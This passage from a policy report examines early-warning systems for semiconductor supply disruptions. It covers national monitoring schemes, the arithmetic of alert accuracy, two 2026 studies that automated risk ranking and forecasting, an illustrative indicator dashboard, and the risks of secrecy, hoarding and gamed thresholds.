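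Companies on the platform would not have to answer individual requests from the Commission. This should persuade many to join, but it could also leave officials without the most useful figure, the number of weeks of stock each company holds. Only "domestic" companies could join, so the firms that make accelerators and HBM in Asia would probably remain outside. The Commission could question them if they sell in the EU, but it might struggle to enforce an answer from a company with no European plant.

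The revision is not yet law. In November the Council was still preparing its position, according to BILL's *Chips Act 2.0*, a legislative tracker. The Commission plans to publish a crisis manual by mid-2027.

### American, Korean and Japanese systems

In September 2021, when carmakers were short of chips, the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers and their customers about inventories, orders, delivery times and major buyers. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo threatened to use legal powers if too few companies replied. TSMC said it would not reveal confidential customer data. More than 150 organisations had responded by the November deadline. Commerce reported in January 2022 that the median buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than five in 2021.

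The survey came close to measuring time to survive, but its results appeared 11 weeks after the deadline, long after five days' stock would have run out. A government needs to collect such figures regularly, before it has any reason to worry. Even when companies are legally required to answer, they may not have the information. In 2024 the department conducted a compulsory survey about older kinds of chips and found that about half of the companies didn't know where their chips came from.

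In 2024, the department also unveiled SCALE, a tool that scores American industries on many measures of supply risk. It is better suited to finding lasting weaknesses than to predicting when a disruption will start.

South Korea built its early warning system after missing a public signal. On 11 October 2021 China announced new inspections for exports of urea, which diesel lorries need to clean their exhaust. South Korea bought nearly all its industrial urea from China, yet its government did not organise a full response until early November, when drivers were already struggling to find supplies. It then began to monitor about 4,000 imported items with help from embassies and trade offices. A law in force since June 2024 added a supply chain committee and a fund that helps companies find other sources.

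China held up urea shipments again in late 2023. South Korea's monitoring had not ended its dependence on China, which still supplied about 90% of its vehicle urea. But this time South Korea had a larger stock, enough for roughly three months, which gave officials time to respond.

Japan relies more on agreements with companies. Under a 2022 economic security law, ministers designate critical goods, including chips, and subsidise companies that promise a stable supply. Chipmakers that take the money generally have to keep producing for at least ten years. Ministers can also ask other companies in the supply chain for information, but the law only requires those companies to try to answer.

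The OECD recommends that governments share information about markets and policies. Officials have been able to do so through its Semiconductor Informal Exchange Network since 2023, but the network cannot compel anyone to answer. The OECD has also written a common classification of chips and factories, and *Speaking the same chip language*, by Samek, Silva and Van de Put, makes the case for using one. Conflicting forecasts of America's share of advanced chip production in 2030 show why a common classification is needed, since they define "advanced" differently.

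None of these governments publishes a full record of its alerts and what followed, so outsiders can't calculate how often the systems are right.

### How often an alert is right

An indicator's hit rate is the share of disruptions it flags. Its false alarm rate is the share of quiet periods in which it goes off. Both depend on how officials define a disruption. The helium warnings of March 2026 were correct if a disruption means a sharp rise in price, but false alarms if it means a cut in advanced chip output.

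Suppose a government watches 50 nodes for five years and checks each one every quarter, which makes 1,000 checks. Disruptions come in 5% of quarters. The indicator catches 80% of them and gives a false alarm in 10% of quiet quarters:

disruptions caught = 50 × 80% = 40  
false alarms = 950 × 10% = 95  
share of alerts that are right = 40 ÷ (40 + 95) = 30%

Most alerts are false alarms because quarters without a disruption outnumber quarters with one by 19 to 1. The indicator is still useful, since an alert raises the chance of a disruption from 5% to 30%, and having no alert lowers it to about 1%. But if disruptions occurred in only 1% of quarters, just 7% of alerts would be right.

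Whether to act on an alert depends on the cost. A precaution is worth taking, on average, if:

cost of the precaution < chance of disruption × loss it would prevent

If a precaution would prevent a $100 million loss, a 30% chance of disruption justifies spending up to $30 million on it. Officials can therefore make phone calls and check inventories after a fairly weak alert, but should wait for better evidence before buying a year's supply of a metal.

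The alert also has to come early enough:

usable warning = lead time − reporting delay

The precaution must take less time than the notice the warning provides. Samsung's strike vote, for example, gave nine weeks' notice, which was far too short for a customer to approve a new HBM supplier.

A second indicator can greatly improve the odds. Suppose it has the same hit and false alarm rates as the first, and the two make mistakes independently. Officials could issue an alert only when both go off, or when either does.

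| Rule | Disruptions caught, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 950 | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Both, if independent | 32 | About 10 | 77% |
| Both, if correlated | 36 | About 48 | 43% |
| Either, if independent | 48 | About 181 | 21% |

Requiring both indicators removes 90% of the false alarms but misses eight more disruptions. The correlated case assumes that the second indicator repeats half of the first one's false alarms and flags 90% of the disruptions that the first one catches. If the two always agreed, adding the second would leave the figure at 30%.

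Many supply chain indicators are correlated. Two newspaper reports based on the same supplier's remark provide little more evidence than one. Memory prices and hyperscalers' spending forecasts both rise with AI demand. For helium, ship tracking and the fabs' own stock figures would make a better pair, because switching off a ship's transponder does not change how much helium a fab has in storage.

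Nobody knows these rates precisely, because serious disruptions are rare. If an indicator caught four of the last five disruptions, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true hit rate runs from about 28% to 99%. At a rate of one disruption every 20 quarters, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that a given node will have none in five years. False alarm rates are easier to estimate because most quarters have no disruption. Analysts can pool events from different nodes to get a larger sample, but an indicator that works for neon may fail for packaging machines.

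### Two attempts to automate the work

Researchers tried to automate parts of this work in two studies from September 2026. Salkić and colleagues built a risk-ranking system for a European industry alliance. The alliance plots each risk and opportunity on a matrix by its likely effect in euros and the resources needed to deal with it.

The language model GPT-4o extracted every risk and opportunity it found in public documents from Intel, Infineon, Texas Instruments, Air Liquide and the wafer maker Siltronic. After the system merged near-duplicates, 76,207 items remained. A formula scored each item by its category, age and links to past events. GPT-4o then adjusted the scores of each company's top 100 risks and top 100 opportunities for their relevance to chipmaking and to Europe.

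A second language model checked 500 items and judged 76.0% valid and another 16.6% partly valid. All the invalid items came from documents about a different company. An expert then ranked ten risks and ten opportunities for each company. The system's rankings correlated with the expert's at 0.55 for risks and 0.72 for opportunities, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation for risks ranged from 0.24 for Siltronic to 0.97 for Infineon, which employs four of the paper's six authors.

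There was only one expert for each company, and the experts could see the system's scores, which probably raised the agreement. Nobody measured how many risks the system missed. Trade restrictions featured prominently for all five companies, partly because the formula gave geopolitical risks the highest weight. A newer model than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, would probably make fewer mistakes in reading the documents. More importantly, the study did not test whether highly ranked risks later caused disruptions. The system may help officials decide which risks to watch, but there is no evidence yet that it can warn them when a disruption is likely.

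In *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk*, Hur and Samtani (2026) tested predictions against later results. They built a network of 15,186 companies, linked by supply relationships and ownership, and added financial accounts, trade figures, disasters and news events from 2010 to 2024. Their model learned how strongly problems spread along each kind of link, so a problem at a supplier's supplier could affect a company's forecast a quarter later. They trained it on the first 48 quarters, tuned it on the next six and tested it on the last six, for 116 semiconductor firms.

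| Forecast | Average error, best rival model | Average error, new model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, one quarter ahead | $227.5 million | $173.8 million | 23.6% |
| Revenue, two quarters ahead | $295.2 million | $282.1 million | 4.4% |
| Inventory, one quarter ahead | $172.4 million | $162.8 million | 5.6% |
| Inventory, two quarters ahead | $218.3 million | $201.5 million | 7.7% |

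The best competing method for forecasting revenue one quarter ahead used no supply links. Adding links to it in a simpler way that treated suppliers and customers alike made the forecast worse ($246.2 million). A map of suppliers is therefore not enough to improve a forecast, and the method has to distinguish between kinds of relationship.

These results are preliminary. Hur and Samtani ran each model once and reported no significance tests. The six test quarters, from mid-2023 to the end of 2024, fell within a single AI boom. They included only firms with complete records for all 60 quarters, which leaves out companies that went bankrupt or were sold. They have not yet compared the model with analysts' forecasts.

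The model also predicts company finances, and weak demand can reduce revenue as easily as a broken supply chain can. Its best result was for forecasts one quarter ahead, which leave little time to act. If companies publish their accounts five weeks after a quarter ends, a forecast for the following quarter arrives with eight weeks of that quarter left. Forecasts two quarters ahead would be more useful to a government, but for revenue they were barely better than the best competing model's.

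### A small dashboard

A government could start with a few indicators and an inexpensive first response to each. The thresholds below are illustrative, and officials should test them on past data before relying on them.

| Node | Indicator | Source | Delay | Threshold | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM makers in South Korea | Strike vote | Union announcements | Same day | Members approve a strike and the union sets a date | Ask chip designers how many weeks of HBM they hold |
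| TSMC's CoWoS packaging | Delivery time for machines | Toolmakers and trade press | Weeks | Two months longer than planned | Ask ASE, Amkor and Intel what they could take on |
| Gulf gas and helium | LNG tankers leaving through Hormuz | Ship tracking | Days | Half the normal number for two weeks | Ask fabs and gas suppliers for their helium stocks |
| Chinese gallium | Exports by destination | Chinese customs | Three to seven weeks | Under a quarter of normal for one month | Ask users for stocks; compare prices inside and outside China |
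| Chinese minerals under the trade truce | Expiry date of a suspended control | Official notices | Same day | No extension two weeks before expiry | Privately remind importers of the date |
| Leading-edge fabs in Taiwan | Power cut after an earthquake | Taipower and TSMC | Hours | Power off for more than an hour | Ask TSMC which machines are damaged |

If the gallium threshold were two bad months of exports, the one-month halt in April 2026 would not have triggered an alert. But if exports stopped on the first day of a month, the second month's figures would appear about 11 weeks after the halt began, and American users could already have run through their nine weeks of stock. It makes sense to ask for stock figures after one bad month and save expensive measures until a second source confirms the problem.

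Capital spending is too imprecise for this table, but officials could review it once a year when they decide which nodes to watch.

### Secrecy, hoarding and gaming

Companies have good reason to keep their stock levels secret, because a supplier that knows a customer is about to run out can charge more. Orgalim's *Chips Act 2 From Crisis to Strategic Vision*, a position paper from Europe's technology industries, opposes mandatory reporting on supply chains. SEMI Europe (2026), which represents chip companies and their suppliers, wants regular consultation with governments but asks them to keep the data confidential.

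The think tank interface, formerly called SNV, raised the more basic objection that governments are not part of the supply chain, lack the trust and incentives needed to get good data, and will not forecast demand or shortages better than the industry does. This is persuasive for ordinary changes in demand, which the industry itself often gets wrong. It is less persuasive for shortages that governments cause, because officials may see trouble coming before the industry does, as they did with Nexperia.

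Officials can also ask companies for less data. To estimate time to survive, they need to know roughly how many weeks' supply of a part each company holds, perhaps in bands such as "under four" or "four to eight". They don't need prices or customers' names.

A public alert can cause the shortage it predicts. Suppose buyers use 100 units a week, suppliers make 100, and buyers normally keep four weeks' stock. If an alert leads buyers to double their stock over the next eight weeks, they will order 1,200 units while suppliers make only 800, so a third of the orders will go unfilled even if nothing else goes wrong. The rush for gallium and germanium in July 2023 was similar.

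Keeping an alert secret also does harm, mostly to smaller buyers, because large ones such as Nvidia often learn of trouble directly from their suppliers. A reasonable compromise is to contact the affected suppliers and users first, then publish the alert once extra supply or a rationing plan is ready. Officials should prepare for leaks, because a rumour of a secret warning could cause more hoarding than the warning itself.

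Governments and companies can also game published thresholds. A government that wanted to restrict exports quietly could keep them just above the level that triggers an alert. Companies might exaggerate a shortage to get subsidies or priority orders. The European Commission's proposal partly addresses this by limiting priority orders to companies that have already tried to reduce their own risk, and by letting the Commission ask for proof. Governments can publish the indicators but keep the exact thresholds private. They can also check each indicator against a source that the same company or government does not control.
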